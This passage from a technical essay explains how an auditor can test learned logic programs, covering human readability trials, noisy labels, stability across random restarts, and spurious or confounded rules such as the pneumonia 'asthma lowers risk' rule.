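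Readers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they will notice mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people saw models' predictions of New York apartment prices. Only some of them could see how the model calculated its prices. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The models were sums of weighted features, so the result may not apply to logical rules. It is still a good reason to test whether people can find a model's errors separately from whether they can predict its output.

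### A test that an auditor can run

The participants should be people who would use or check the rules at work, such as loan officers, and not the engineers who built the system. The auditor randomly divides them into two groups. Both groups study the same past cases with the system's decisions, and one group also receives the rules. Everyone then predicts the system's decisions on new cases. A loan officer can guess without the rules that an applicant with three defaults will be refused, so the auditor has to compare the two groups' accuracy to see what the rules contribute.

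The choice of cases affects the scores. If a lender approves 80 percent of applications, a reader who always answers "approve" will be right about 80 percent of the time on a random sample. The auditor should therefore use equal numbers of approvals and refusals. The auditor should also include pairs of applicants who differ in one fact that changes the decision, and some cases where the rules give a result an expert would not expect. If the trained model makes the decisions, its output is the correct answer. Even someone who reads the rules perfectly will then miss the decisions that the rules do not cover.

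In the second part, readers look for errors that the auditor has planted. A small change is often enough. In the water company's program, the helper pred2 says that two pumps draw power from the same source:

```
pred2(X,Y) ← powered_by(X,Z), powered_by(Y,Z)
```

Changing the last Z to W removes the requirement that a pump and its backup share a power supply. The program then flags every pump that has a backup, as long as each has some power supply. Other useful errors are a missing condition, a relation that runs in the wrong direction, and a condition with its "not" removed.

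Some rules must stay intact, and readers should not know how many. A reader who flags nine of ten altered rules but also eight of ten intact ones can hardly tell them apart. The group without rules looks for the same faults in a list of the altered program's decisions. If that group finds as many faults as the group with rules, the rules have not made checking any easier.

Readers should also state how confident they are in each answer, since a confident wrong answer is more dangerous than an admitted doubt. They should explain each helper in their own words too, because people can make mostly correct predictions and still misunderstand, as the students who misnamed "grandfather" did. The order of presentation may also matter. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that people understood some pairs of concepts better when they learned them in a particular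 order. An auditor could therefore show the definition of a helper before the rules that use it.

The test needs enough readers to detect a realistic difference. With 20 people in each group, it has roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, which is somewhat smaller than the gain from Metagol's rules. Detecting half that difference takes about 80 people in each group. Few hospitals could spare 160 doctors, so a small trial that finds no benefit may have had too few readers to detect one. Individual readers' mistakes are still useful to know about. If three of five engineers overlook the missing power source, the water company learns that it can't rely on a single engineer to check the program.

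## Testing the effect of noisy labels and random starts

Staff who follow a learned rule perfectly may still repeat a mistake in the training data. Lenders and hospitals get their labels from people filling in forms, and some of those labels are wrong. The learned program can also depend on the random weights at the start of training. An auditor can test for both problems by retraining the system and checking whether it learns the same rules.

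### Why a loss tolerates wrong labels

Exact-fit ILP accepts a program only if it agrees with every label. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* shows that this can fail badly when some labels are wrong. Its experiment uses records of marriages between 15 families in Renaissance Florence. A hidden program determines which families an influence starting from the Medici reaches, and the learner receives 300 labels, some of them flipped at random. One learner discarded every candidate program that contradicted a label. With 5, 10 or 20 percent of the labels flipped, it ran out of candidates in every run and got almost half of its final answers wrong. Running out was practically unavoidable, because there were only 14 families to ask about, so each came up about 21 times and its labels soon contradicted each other. Another learner only reduced a candidate's weight each time it contradicted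 a label. With 10 percent of the labels flipped, its final error rate was 0.4 percent.

Gradient descent on a loss is similarly forgiving. Suppose the correct rule covers 100 examples and ten of them have the wrong label. If the model gives all 100 the same score s, the average cross-entropy loss is

$$-\left[0.9 \ln s + 0.1 \ln(1-s)\right]$$

The loss is lowest at s = 0.9, at 0.33, and rises to 0.47 at s = 0.99 and 0.69 at s = 0.5. Training therefore moves the score towards 0.9, and the model classifies all 100 examples correctly, including the ten with wrong labels.

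Noise can leave the predictions correct and still add false rules to the program that people read. In the original system, a pair of rules with all the probability gives the facts it supports a score of 1, so the model can lower that score to 0.9 only by moving some probability to other pairs. With three steps of inference, and no other pair supporting the same facts, the correct pair ends up with about 0.54. The remaining 0.46 goes to other pairs, and the software prints every rule with a probability above 0.1.

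The tolerance fails when wrong labels outnumber right ones in a group of examples that a candidate rule can pick out. In small groups this can happen by chance. If each label has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a group of three has mostly wrong labels 2.8 percent of the time, compared with about 0.015 percent for a group of ten. If a template allows 100 rules that each pick out a different group of three, about three of those groups will have mostly wrong labels, and a false rule will fit each of them better than the true rule does.

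### What the 2018 experiment measured

Evans and Grefenstette tested their system's tolerance of mislabelled examples on six tasks. Before each run, they picked a fixed share of the examples at random and swapped them between the positive and negative sets. The wrong labels stayed the same throughout training. The table shows the mean squared error on test data at four levels of mislabelling.

| Task | 10% | 20% | 30% | 90% |
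|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.425 | 0.727 |
| Less than | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.753 |
| Member of a list | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.034 | 0.182 |
| Son | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.400 | 0.504 |
| Connectedness | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.250 | 0.833 |
| Undirected edge | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.499 |

Evans and Grefenstette write that with 10 percent of the labels wrong, the system still finds a perfect answer on five of the six tasks, but their figures show zero error on only four. They describe performance with up to 20 percent of the labels wrong as reasonable, which is fair for some tasks but overstates performance on others. With 30 percent wrong, the system's error on Predecessor and Son was above 0.25, the error of a model that gives every fact a score of 0.5.

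These figures measure prediction, so we can learn little about the rules from them. An error of 0.171 on Son could come from a crisp program that is wrong about 17 percent of the test facts. It could also come from a model whose scores are all off by 0.41, which is unsure but puts every prediction on the right side of 0.5. An auditor would treat these as very different results. Evans and Grefenstette did not report how often the noisy runs produced the correct program.

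The noise test in *GLIDR* has the same limitation. It gave a random share of the training facts the wrong relation, so that "mother" might become "nephew". On three datasets, the system's ability to rank the right answer first fell only slightly until about half of the facts were wrong. This result is not comparable with Evans and Grefenstette's because the kinds of noise differ. Yes-or-no labels contain no information when half of them are wrong, but if half of the facts have the wrong relation and the errors are spread over many relations, the right one is still by far the most common.

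### Whether the right rule comes back

To measure rule recovery, Sharifi and colleagues generated examples from three known rules, flipped between 5 and 45 percent of the labels at random, and checked whether the program extracted from ANDRE matched the known rule. The simplest rule had two conditions, and the others added alternative ways to reach the same conclusion.

| Known rule | Examples | Noise levels with recovery | Noise levels without |
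|---|---|---|---|
| Two conditions | 200 | 10, 20, 25% | 30% |
| Two alternatives, four conditions in all | 500 | 5, 15, 25% | 35, 45% |
| Three alternatives, seven conditions in all | 1,000 | 5, 10, 15% | 20, 25% |

ANDRE recovered the rule in 9 of the 14 settings. DFORL, an earlier differentiable system that also works without templates, recovered it in one, which had the simplest rule and 10 percent noise.

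An auditor could not have identified the correct programs from their test accuracy. ANDRE scored 71 percent both when it recovered the two-condition rule at 25 percent noise and when it failed to recover the seven-condition rule at 20 percent. Some of the test labels were probably wrong too, since the accuracy of the recovered rules is close to the share of correct labels. Even the true rule can score only about 75 percent when a quarter of the test labels are wrong. A hospital that tests a program on its own imperfect records has the same difficulty telling whether the program is correct.

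Sharifi and colleagues give a single verdict for each setting, so an auditor can't tell from the 9 out of 14 how often another random sample of the same size would have led to the same result. They also knew that the data were noisy and raised ANDRE's entropy limit for keeping a condition from 0.4 to 0.8. A condition with probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 has an entropy of 0.73, so it would be in the rule at a limit of 0.8 but not at 0.4. Few operators know what share of their labels is wrong, so an auditor can ask for the program at both limits and check which conditions differ.

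Noise can also make extraction less reliable. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* compares a learner in the style of differentiable ILP with the program extracted from it on the Florentine data. With 150 labels, the extracted program got 5.4 percent of the facts wrong at 10 percent noise and 13.8 percent wrong at 20 percent noise. The best-fitting set of conclusions that any program could produce got 0.0 and 1.6 percent wrong, respectively. With 300 labels and 20 percent noise, the trained model made no mistakes, but its extracted program got 5.0 percent of the facts wrong.

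Nearly all of these errors were missing conclusions. The trained model often combined several weak rules to reach a conclusion, as Neural LP does, and the threshold removed all of those rules. The problem almost disappeared on a taxonomy of carnivores in which only one rule could lead to each fact. Under most real policies, several rules can lead to the same decision, so an operator that plans to use the extracted program should run the noise tests on it as well as on the model.

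### Symbolic learners tolerate noise too

Some ILP systems require rules to fit every label exactly, but not all do. Evans and Grefenstette present tolerance of noise as a main advantage over traditional ILP systems, which they say "will not be able to learn the intended rule" if any label is wrong. This is true of the systems that require an exact fit, but not of ILP in general. In *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, Law, Russo and Broda (2018) set out to refute the claim and point to rule learners from the 1990s that already coped with noisy data.

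Their own system, ILASP3, searches for discrete rules with a logic solver, without gradients. Each example has a penalty, and a program's score is its length plus the penalties of the examples it gets wrong. Suppose a correct program has a length of 5 and contradicts three wrong labels with a penalty of 10 each. Its score is 35, so a program that fits every label scores lower only if its length is less than 35. ILASP3 is guaranteed to find the lowest-scoring program in its list of candidates.

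Law and colleagues ran ILASP3 on five of the six tasks, with training and test data that Evans and Grefenstette had supplied. On most of them, the two systems had similar errors with up to 40 percent of the labels wrong. The comparison shows that a symbolic learner can tolerate noise, but not which method is better, because the systems chose from different sets of candidate rules and it again measured prediction error instead of recovery. In another test, ILASP3 learned to recognise graphs with a round trip that visits every point exactly once. With enough example graphs, its accuracy was well over 90 percent even when a fifth of them were mislabelled.

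This weakens the case for differentiable ILP when the facts are already in a table. A lender with such data could use a symbolic learner, which has no weights to round, so the model and the program would be the same. Differentiable ILP keeps its advantage when a neural network has to supply the facts. ILASP3 also has to list every candidate rule before it starts, which limits the size of the problems it can handle, though the original differentiable system has the same drawback.

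Any method that tolerates noise can also treat rare but genuine cases as noise. Law and colleagues used data from video recordings to learn when two people start or stop meeting. Only 22 of the 24,530 examples contained such a change. They write that with equal penalties, ILASP3 would probably have treated those 22 as noise and returned an empty program, so they raised the penalty for each to 100. A loss function that weights all examples equally has the same weakness. If 22 patients in a large hospital database had a dangerous reaction to a drug, the learned rules could miss them all and still fit the data almost perfectly. An auditor should therefore ask how training weighted rare outcomes.

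### Scattered errors and systematic errors

When more than half of the labels are wrong, we should expect a learner to learn the opposite of the true rule. ILASP3 did this on the "less than" task, where it learned "greater than or equal to". Evans and Grefenstette note that if somebody swapped every label in the task about even numbers, their system would learn the rule for odd numbers, and the entropy, their measure of indecision, would be zero. Zero entropy therefore doesn't show that a rule is correct. A lender could swap every label by accident if it bought another bank's records and overlooked that the bank used 1 for "repaid" instead of "defaulted".

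Far fewer errors are enough if they are concentrated in one place. Suppose ten clinics each supply ten patient records, and the true rule for who needs a follow-up is

```
flag(X) ← high_reading(X), has_symptoms(X)
```

None of the ten patients at clinic B meets these conditions. If ten wrong labels are scattered evenly, with one at each clinic, the true rule agrees with 90 of the 100 labels. The learner could add this rule:

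```
flag(X) ← from_clinic_b(X)
```

The addition would fit the one wrong label at clinic B but contradict the nine right ones. The program would then match only 82 labels, so the true rule still fits the labels best.

Suppose that all ten wrong labels come from clinic B, where the software ticks the follow-up box by default. The true rule agrees with 90 labels, but adding a rule that marks every clinic B record for follow-up makes the program agree with all 100. A penalty on length would hardly discourage this, since one short rule removes ten errors. More training would only give the clinic rule more weight, and the rule would also fit the labels of test records from the same clinics.

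Leaving out the predicate from_clinic_b would block this rule in the original system, which has no constants. But another predicate might still identify the clinic, such as one for a type of scanner that only clinic B owns.

A more reliable check is to have an expert relabel some of the records. An expert who relabels 20 of the 100 records, chosen at random, has about a one in ten chance of missing all ten errors. An expert who relabels two records from each clinic is certain to find two wrong labels at clinic B and none elsewhere, which also points to the cause.

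### Success by random start

Even with perfect labels, the original system often fails to find the right program. Evans and Grefenstette trained it 200 times on each of 20 tasks, with different random weights at the start. They counted a run as successful if its mean squared error on test data was below 0.0001. On 11 tasks every run succeeded, and on four more the rate was between 92 and 97 percent. These are the other five:

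| Task | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Fizz (multiples of three) | 10% |
| Buzz (multiples of five) | 14% |
| Even numbers, with a helper for "two more than" | 48.5% |
| Next to a red point in a graph | 50.5% |
| Uncle | 70% |

All five need at least one invented predicate. An auditor who saw only one Fizz run would have a 90% chance of seeing a wrong program.

Evans and Grefenstette reply that this is not a serious problem, because one can train the system, say, 100 times and keep the run with the lowest training loss. They argue that this run will also do well on new data, since the system can learn only general rules and cannot memorise particular numbers. This is a good answer for clean data, because even if only 10 percent of runs succeed, the chance that all 100 fail is about 1 in 38,000.

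It does not survive noisy labels. The Fizz task has seven training examples. The numbers 0, 3 and 6 are positive, and 1, 2, 4 and 5 are negative. Suppose somebody mislabels 6 as negative. The following program then fits all seven labels, where pred1(Y,X) means that X is three more than Y:

```
fizz(X) ← zero(X)
fizz(X) ← zero(Y), pred1(Y,X)
```

The wrong program, with zero(Y) in its second rule, accepts only 0 and 3. The correct program has fizz(Y) there instead, so it also accepts 6, which contradicts the wrong label. Both programs fit the same rule template and have the same length. If any of the 100 runs produces the wrong program, it will have a lower training loss than the correct one and will be selected over it. The wrong program contains only general rules, as the argument requires, but it fails on 9, 12 and every later multiple of three.

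Noisy labels also make failed runs harder to detect. With clean labels, a successful run has a loss close to zero, so a high loss suggests that training got stuck. If one label in ten is wrong at random, even a good model will have an average loss of about 0.33, and the operator cannot easily tell whether a similar loss comes from the labels or from a bad start. Evans and Grefenstette's experiments do not show how often this matters, because all six tasks in their noise experiment are among the 11 that the system solves from every start. It would be safer to choose between runs by comparing them on a small set of labels that experts have checked. In the Fizz example, one correct label for 6 or 9 would be enough.

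### Retraining as an audit test

To measure stability, the auditor first has to decide when two programs count as the same. Comparing their text is too strict. In another experiment on the Florentine data, with correct labels, *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* restarted training 30 times for each of 20 hidden programs. The learner reached the right conclusions in 99.8 percent of the 600 runs, but the 30 restarts for each program produced an average of 29 different sets of rules.

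However, comparing only the programs' conclusions on the training data can miss differences between them. Many of those sets of rules differ about marriage ties that the influence of the Medici never reaches. These differences have no effect when the influence starts with the Medici, but they could matter if it started with another family. An auditor should therefore also compare the programs on changed background facts. Software can decide exactly whether two programs without recursion always agree. No general method exists for recursive programs, so the auditor has to run both on many datasets and look for a disagreement.

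The auditor then retrains the system from many random starts, groups equivalent programs and counts how often the most common one appears. If the same program appears in 18 of 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 70 and 97 percent. If it appears in 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 83 and 94 percent. That many runs is practical for small systems. ANDRE took 3.5 minutes on a medical knowledge base, so 100 runs would take about six hours.

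Changing the random start does not change the data, so the auditor should also resample the records. The usual method is to train on a new dataset of the same size, drawn at random with replacement. This exposes rules that depend on a handful of records, but it would rarely remove the clinic rule, because the new dataset almost always includes some of clinic B's ten records. Leaving out one clinic at a time does remove it. If a rule disappears whenever a particular clinic, branch or data supplier is left out, someone should check that source's labels.

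Adding noise on purpose shows how much margin a rule has. The auditor flips a further 5, 10 or 20 percent of the labels and records when the rule stops returning. If a share e of the labels is already wrong at random and the auditor flips a share f, the new share of wrong labels is

$$e + f - 2ef$$

If 10 percent of the labels are already wrong and the auditor flips 10 percent at random, the total error is 18 percent rather than 20, because some of the flips correct earlier errors. A rule that disappears when the auditor flips another 5 percent may already depend on which clerks happened to make mistakes. The auditor should also flip all the labels in one small group at a time to see how few systematic errors can create a false rule.

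None of these tests shows that a stable rule is the right one. To estimate how often the system finds the right rule, the auditor can keep the operator's real records, replace the labels with those a known rule would give, add noise, and check whether the system recovers that rule. Repeating this many times gives a recovery rate on data with the operator's own gaps and correlations, which the random inputs in ANDRE's experiment lacked. If the system recovers a known four-condition lending rule in only 30 percent of runs, the auditor has little reason to trust a four-condition rule that the system learned from the real labels.

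The auditor should also compare the programs applicant by applicant. Two programs that are not equivalent may still agree on 99 percent of loan applications, but for the other 1 percent, the decision depends on the random start. Programs can also reach the same decision for different reasons. Suppose 60 of 100 programs refuse an applicant because of high debt and the other 40 because of a new job. The lender can accurately state the reason its program used, as American credit law requires, but different starting weights could have led to a different reason for the same applicant.

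## Looking for rules built on spurious correlations

Most training data fit more than one rule, and the labels alone are not enough to determine which rule is true. A learner can therefore return a false rule even when every label is correct and every random start produces the same rule.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a railway company has inspected 40 bridges and wants to learn which ones are unsafe. These are its records:

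| Cracked | Heavy traffic | Steel | Bridges | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 10 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 10 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 10 | no |
| no | no | no | 10 | no |

Two rules match all 40 labels:

```
unsafe(X) ← cracked(X), heavy_traffic(X)
unsafe(X) ← cracked(X), steel(X)
```

The traffic rule and the steel rule give the same results because the company happened to build steel bridges on its busy lines and concrete ones on its quiet lines. But the traffic rule flags a cracked concrete bridge on a busy line, while the steel rule classifies it as safe.

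The loss cannot separate them. If the two rules have probabilities $w_1$ and $w_2$ and both give the result c for every training example, their share of the weighted average is

$$w_1 c + w_2 c = (w_1 + w_2)\,c$$

Only the sum matters, so the loss is the same whether the probability goes to the traffic rule or the steel rule.

Entropy is no better as a guide, because it can fall almost to zero without any evidence for one rule over the other. Under plain gradient descent, the weight of each fitting rule rises at a rate proportional to its current probability, so the rule that starts ahead pulls further ahead. Suppose the steel rule starts at 0.3, the traffic rule at 0.2 and a wrong rule at 0.5. By the time the wrong rule has fallen to 0.01, the steel rule has 0.82 and the traffic rule 0.17. With more training, the traffic rule drops below 0.1, and software with that threshold prints only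 the steel rule. (Many optimisers rescale the steps for each weight, which weakens this effect but adds no evidence.)

Testing on more bridges from the same network doesn't help either, since both rules will score 100 percent as long as the busy bridges are the steel ones. A single cracked concrete bridge on a busy line would help, because if engineers find it unsafe, the steel rule is wrong. The traffic rule still isn't proven, because a program containing both rules would flag this bridge too. To exclude that program, engineers would also need to find a cracked steel bridge on a quiet line that is safe.

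When several rules fit the data equally well, the learner's set-up determines which one it learns. If nobody recorded traffic, the learner can't form the true rule and learns the steel rule instead. The template can also exclude the true rule. Many learners prefer short rules, which helps when the false rule is the true one with an extra condition, but hurts when the false rule is simpler. If one contractor had built the ten unsafe bridges and no others, these learners would prefer a rule with the single condition built_by_smith(X) to both of the rules above.

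*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of such failures, adds that models tend to rely on the wrong feature when the right one is noisier. In the example, a wrong traffic count for one cracked bridge would make the steel rule fit better than the true rule.

The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise from data collection. Its example is a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often in nature. If only the waterbird pictures had a photographer's signature, that correlation would come from how the pictures were collected. The difference matters to an auditor because a correlation that comes from data collection will probably disappear in data from elsewhere, while one that exists in the world may not.

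### A benchmark with a planted correlation

CLEVR-Hans is a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, designed to detect when a model has learned the wrong rule. Pictures in class 1 contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training and validation pictures but can be any colour in the test pictures. Pictures in class 2 contain a small metal cube and a small sphere. The sphere is always metal in the training and validation pictures, but not always in the test pictures. Class 3, with a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, has no planted correlation.

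Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues (2023), in *αILP*, compared their differentiable system with three neural ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Validation (correlation present) | Test (correlation removed) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard image network | 99.6 | 70.3 |
| NeSy | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| NeSy-XIL | 100.0 | 91.3 |
| αILP | 97.6 | 97.5 |

NeSy recognises the objects in a picture and then classifies the picture with a second neural network. NeSy-XIL is the same system with extra training information about which features are misleading. αILP's accuracy hardly changed when the correlation disappeared, even though it had no such information. It used the same kind of object recogniser as NeSy, so the recogniser alone can't explain αILP's advantage.

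At the end of training, one rule for each class had almost all the weight. The test score is high enough to show that the rule for class 1 did not require a grey cube. The system knows eight colours, so such a rule would miss about seven in eight pictures of that class, and the average over three equally large classes could not exceed about 90 percent. A rule for class 2 that required a metal sphere would limit the average to about 94 percent. In αILP's vocabulary, the true rule for class 1 is

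```
class1(X) ← in(A,X), size(A,large), shape(A,cube),
            in(B,X), size(B,large), shape(B,cylinder)
```

The comparison with the neural systems somewhat favors αILP. Those systems chose among three classes, while αILP made a separate yes-or-no classification for each class, and its score is the average of the three. If αILP never made more than one mistake on the same picture, it would get all three classifications right for only about 92.6 percent of pictures, slightly above NeSy-XIL's score.

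αILP also had a lot of help. Its recogniser had already learned from labelled pictures, and its predicates for shape, colour, material and size were exactly those that the class definitions use. A rule could mention at most two objects, which is also what each class needs. The search starts with a rule that says only that the picture contains two objects, then adds conditions one at a time. The true rules need four, five and six added conditions, and Shindo and colleagues set the search depth to 5, 6 and 7. That left room for at most one unnecessary condition.

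They suggest finding a suitable depth by starting small and checking accuracy on validation pictures. This favours short rules, which works on CLEVR-Hans because the false rule is the true rule with the extra condition "grey". But if every training picture in class 1, and no other, had contained a purple object, a one-condition rule about purple objects would have fitted perfectly, and the method would have favoured that rule too.

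Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without the trained recogniser in *Abductive Logical Rule Induction*. Their system, ILP-CoT, uses a language model that can process both pictures and text to list facts about a few pictures and propose some rules. ILP-CoT keeps only the structure of the proposed rules and passes it as a template to Metagol, the classical ILP system, which finds rules that fit the facts. With Qwen-7B, a small model from 2023, ILP-CoT scored 88.4 percent on the validation pictures and 81.9 percent on the test pictures. Qwen-7B scored 51.6 percent on the test pictures when it classified them directly.

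The drop of 6.5 points may be due to the planted correlation, but Peng and colleagues also saw the language model make mistakes when applying the rules to new pictures. Their result for NEUMANN, a differentiable system, is clearer. It scored 97.4 percent on the test with a pre-trained recogniser and 68.2 percent without one. The untrained version did about as badly on the validation pictures, so its errors came from misreading the pictures rather than from the planted correlation.

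The template mattered a great deal. When Peng and colleagues replaced Metagol with Popper, an ILP system that does not use such templates, test accuracy fell to 46.7 percent. An auditor of a system like this should ask to see the language model's proposals, since they determine which rules Metagol can learn.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case of a confounded rule comes from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) trained a rule learner on the records of 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. About 11 percent of the patients had died. One rule predicted low risk for anyone under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. To make the system cautious, the researchers penalized it more for labelling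 a patient who died as low-risk than for the opposite error. When the penalty was 30 times as large, the system labelled 35 percent of the test patients as low-risk, and 99 percent of them had survived.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe another rule that the project's learner found:

```
lower_risk(X) ← asthma(X)
```

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than the average pneumonia patient. Another reason, according to Caruana (2017) in *Transparent ML*, is that people with asthma often seek help sooner.

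The rule described the records correctly, so testing it on more records of the same kind would have confirmed it. But if a hospital had used the rule as the project intended and sent asthmatic patients home, those patients would have lost the treatment that kept them alive.

All of the data came from hospital patients. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wrote in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* that the models were useful only if patients who were very unlikely to die in hospital were also very unlikely to die at home. This assumption failed for some patients. The researchers gave only a general warning and did not identify them, but the doctors could name one such group once they had read the rule.

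The discovery also changed which model the project chose. Its neural networks were the most accurate: on one dataset, they ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression. But if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too. The researchers knew several ways to correct that fault. They rejected the networks because they had no way to find other faults, such as a similar pattern for pregnant women, who might also receive extra care. They chose logistic regression because, although it had also learned the asthma pattern, they could correct that by changing a single weight.

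This case is the best evidence that readable rules can prevent harm, because people noticed a dangerous fault before anyone used the model on patients, and accuracy figures could not have revealed it. But it is only one case, and although Caruana worked on the original project, the 2015 account dates from about twenty years later. The learner was also symbolic and used simple if-then rules about one patient at a time, so the case supports readable rules in general rather than differentiable ILP in particular.

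Whether the asthma rule is wrong depends on its purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the same kind of model good for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under the usual treatment. A hospital that uses the model to choose the treatment needs to know what would happen if the treatment changed.

### Why other faults went unnoticed

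Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of all 14,199 patients with an additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each variable and shows each effect as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, probably because those patients too received faster or more intensive treatment.

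Anyone who reads a program to judge a different model can miss patterns that only the other model learned. According to the AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract of one of Caruana's talks, the rule learner had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the neural network had probably learned those patterns. A doctor could not have found them by reading the rules.

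The asthma rule was unusually easy to catch because it had one condition, concerned a familiar illness, and contradicted what every doctor had learned. Rule sets in the 1997 study had between 90 and 427 rules, so a reviewer could easily have missed a less surprising one.

Confounded rules that point in the expected direction are much harder to find. The pneumonia records also show whether a patient came from a nursing home. Suppose hospitals treated these patients less intensively. The learned rule would link nursing homes to a higher death rate, and doctors would probably accept it without question because residents tend to be old and frail, even though part of the higher death rate would come from less intensive treatment.

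Industry has similar cases. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions models of sheet metal quality that relied on production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal. An engineer might well approve a rule about speed, because rushed work is plausibly worse. Loan officers could just as readily accept a rule that uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race.

### When the true cause has no predicate

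Asthma was a proxy for the treatment a patient was about to receive, which the inputs did not include. A learner with no predicate for the true cause has to use a substitute, which may give just as low a loss. Even without the traffic column, the railway company's data contain a rule that matches all 40 labels. Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that αILP assumes its search space contains rules that classify every example correctly. This is true by design in CLEVR-Hans, but a hospital cannot assume it.

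The pneumonia records contain another likely substitute: a missing value for blood urea nitrogen, a lab test that can indicate kidney damage or heart failure. In Caruana and colleagues' model, patients without a recorded value had a lower risk, which suggests that doctors skip the test for people who look healthy. There is no predicate for "looks healthy to the doctor", so the missing test takes its place. Cooper and colleagues pointed out in their 1997 study that the database also stores normal and missing results in the same way. If a hospital stopped ordering the test to save money, very sick patients would look like healthy ones in the records.

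Adding the missing predicate is not always possible. A new patient's record can't show whether they received intensive care, because that care comes after the decision the model is supposed to inform. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, changed the label instead. They counted an outcome as dire if the patient died within 30 days, had a severe complication, or entered intensive care because of respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. Patients who survived one of these emergencies because of intensive care therefore no longer counted as successes.

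Their data covered 2,287 patients at five institutions, including people treated at home. The rule learner produced 35 rules using 22 variables, none of which was asthma. Asthma may be absent because of the new label, the different patients or the much smaller dataset.

### Tests for confounding

**Data from another site** can expose a rule that depends on how one organisation collects its records. The auditor should check the accuracy of each rule separately, because a rule that fails completely may affect too few people to change overall accuracy noticeably. This test works for the grey cubes but would probably have missed the asthma rule. The pneumonia records came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, and data from a 79th hospital that sent asthmatic patients to intensive care would have shown the same pattern. A fall in accuracy doesn't prove confounding, because the new site may have older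 patients or different equipment.

**Counterfactual cases** show what a model relies on. The auditor changes only one fact and checks whether the output changes. A reader can usually predict the result from the rules of a short printed program, so the test is most useful for a trained model that the rules only partly explain. Pictures are harder to edit, but *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) presents a system that can redraw an image with one attribute of an object replaced.

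The test does not show whether the model is right to rely on that fact. If the auditor changed "asthma" to "no asthma" in a patient's record, the predicted risk would go up, and only somebody who knew about asthma would see the problem. Checking the rule requires real cases, like the cracked concrete bridge, and these may be impossible to get. Randomly assigning pneumonia patients to the hospital or their homes would give ideal data, but according to the 1997 study this would be unethical because some severely ill patients would end up at home.

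**Removing a suspect predicate and retraining** shows whether the learner needs it to reach the same accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the predicate contained information that the others lack, though using that information may or may not be legitimate. If accuracy stays the same, the new rules may use a correlated predicate instead, such as wheezing in place of asthma in the pneumonia records.

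Removing predicates can also prevent a model from learning correct rules. Without colours, αILP could not learn a rule about grey cubes, but it also could not express the rule for class 3, which depends on a blue and a yellow sphere. Removing the asthma predicate would not correct the patient records either. Asthmatic patients would still appear in them as people who survived, so the model could still underestimate their risk.

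**Listing all near-equal rules** is the most direct response to the bridge problem. The original system often has only a few hundred candidates, so software can calculate the loss for each one alone and print every candidate whose loss is close to the lowest. αILP generated about 1,700 to 2,000 candidates for each class in CLEVR-Hans, still a manageable number. For the railway company, the list would show the traffic and steel rules side by side, and the engineers would know which bridge to look for. Retraining from random starts finds some of these rules, but it can miss one that training rarely selects.

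The margin should not be too narrow, because accuracy is often a poor way to tell models apart. The eight models in the 1997 study used between 6 and 46 variables, yet their error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues estimated that it would take between 27,419 and about 2.6 million patients to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any one of the other models. However, no list of rules can reveal a cause that the available predicates cannot express.

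**Causal review by experts** is the only one of these tests that can detect a cause missing from the data. For each condition in a rule, the experts ask why it is associated with the outcome and whether the association would continue if people acted on the rule. Asking the second question immediately reveals the problem with the asthma rule. At least one reviewer should know how the organisation treats people and keeps its records, because a lung specialist who has never worked in these hospitals may not know which patients go straight to intensive care.

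Experts will still tend to question only the rules that surprise them. The auditor can counter this by asking them to write down, for every rule, one way it could be false despite fitting the data. Learned cut-offs deserve particular attention because, as Caruana warns, jumps in risk at round numbers are "almost always" due to human, social or policy effects. In the 2015 model, the risk of death rose suddenly at about age 67, which Caruana and colleagues suggest may be linked to retirement and changes in health insurance. If a rule has a cut-off at 65, the experts should ask what else changes at that age.

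Experts cannot find a confounder that none of them has thought of, and they may not be able to correct for one they find. They can easily delete the asthma rule from a program, but replacing it is harder because the original records contain no asthmatic patients who stayed at home. The doctors would have to estimate from other evidence how much asthma raises the risk.

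## Checking that predicates mean what their names say

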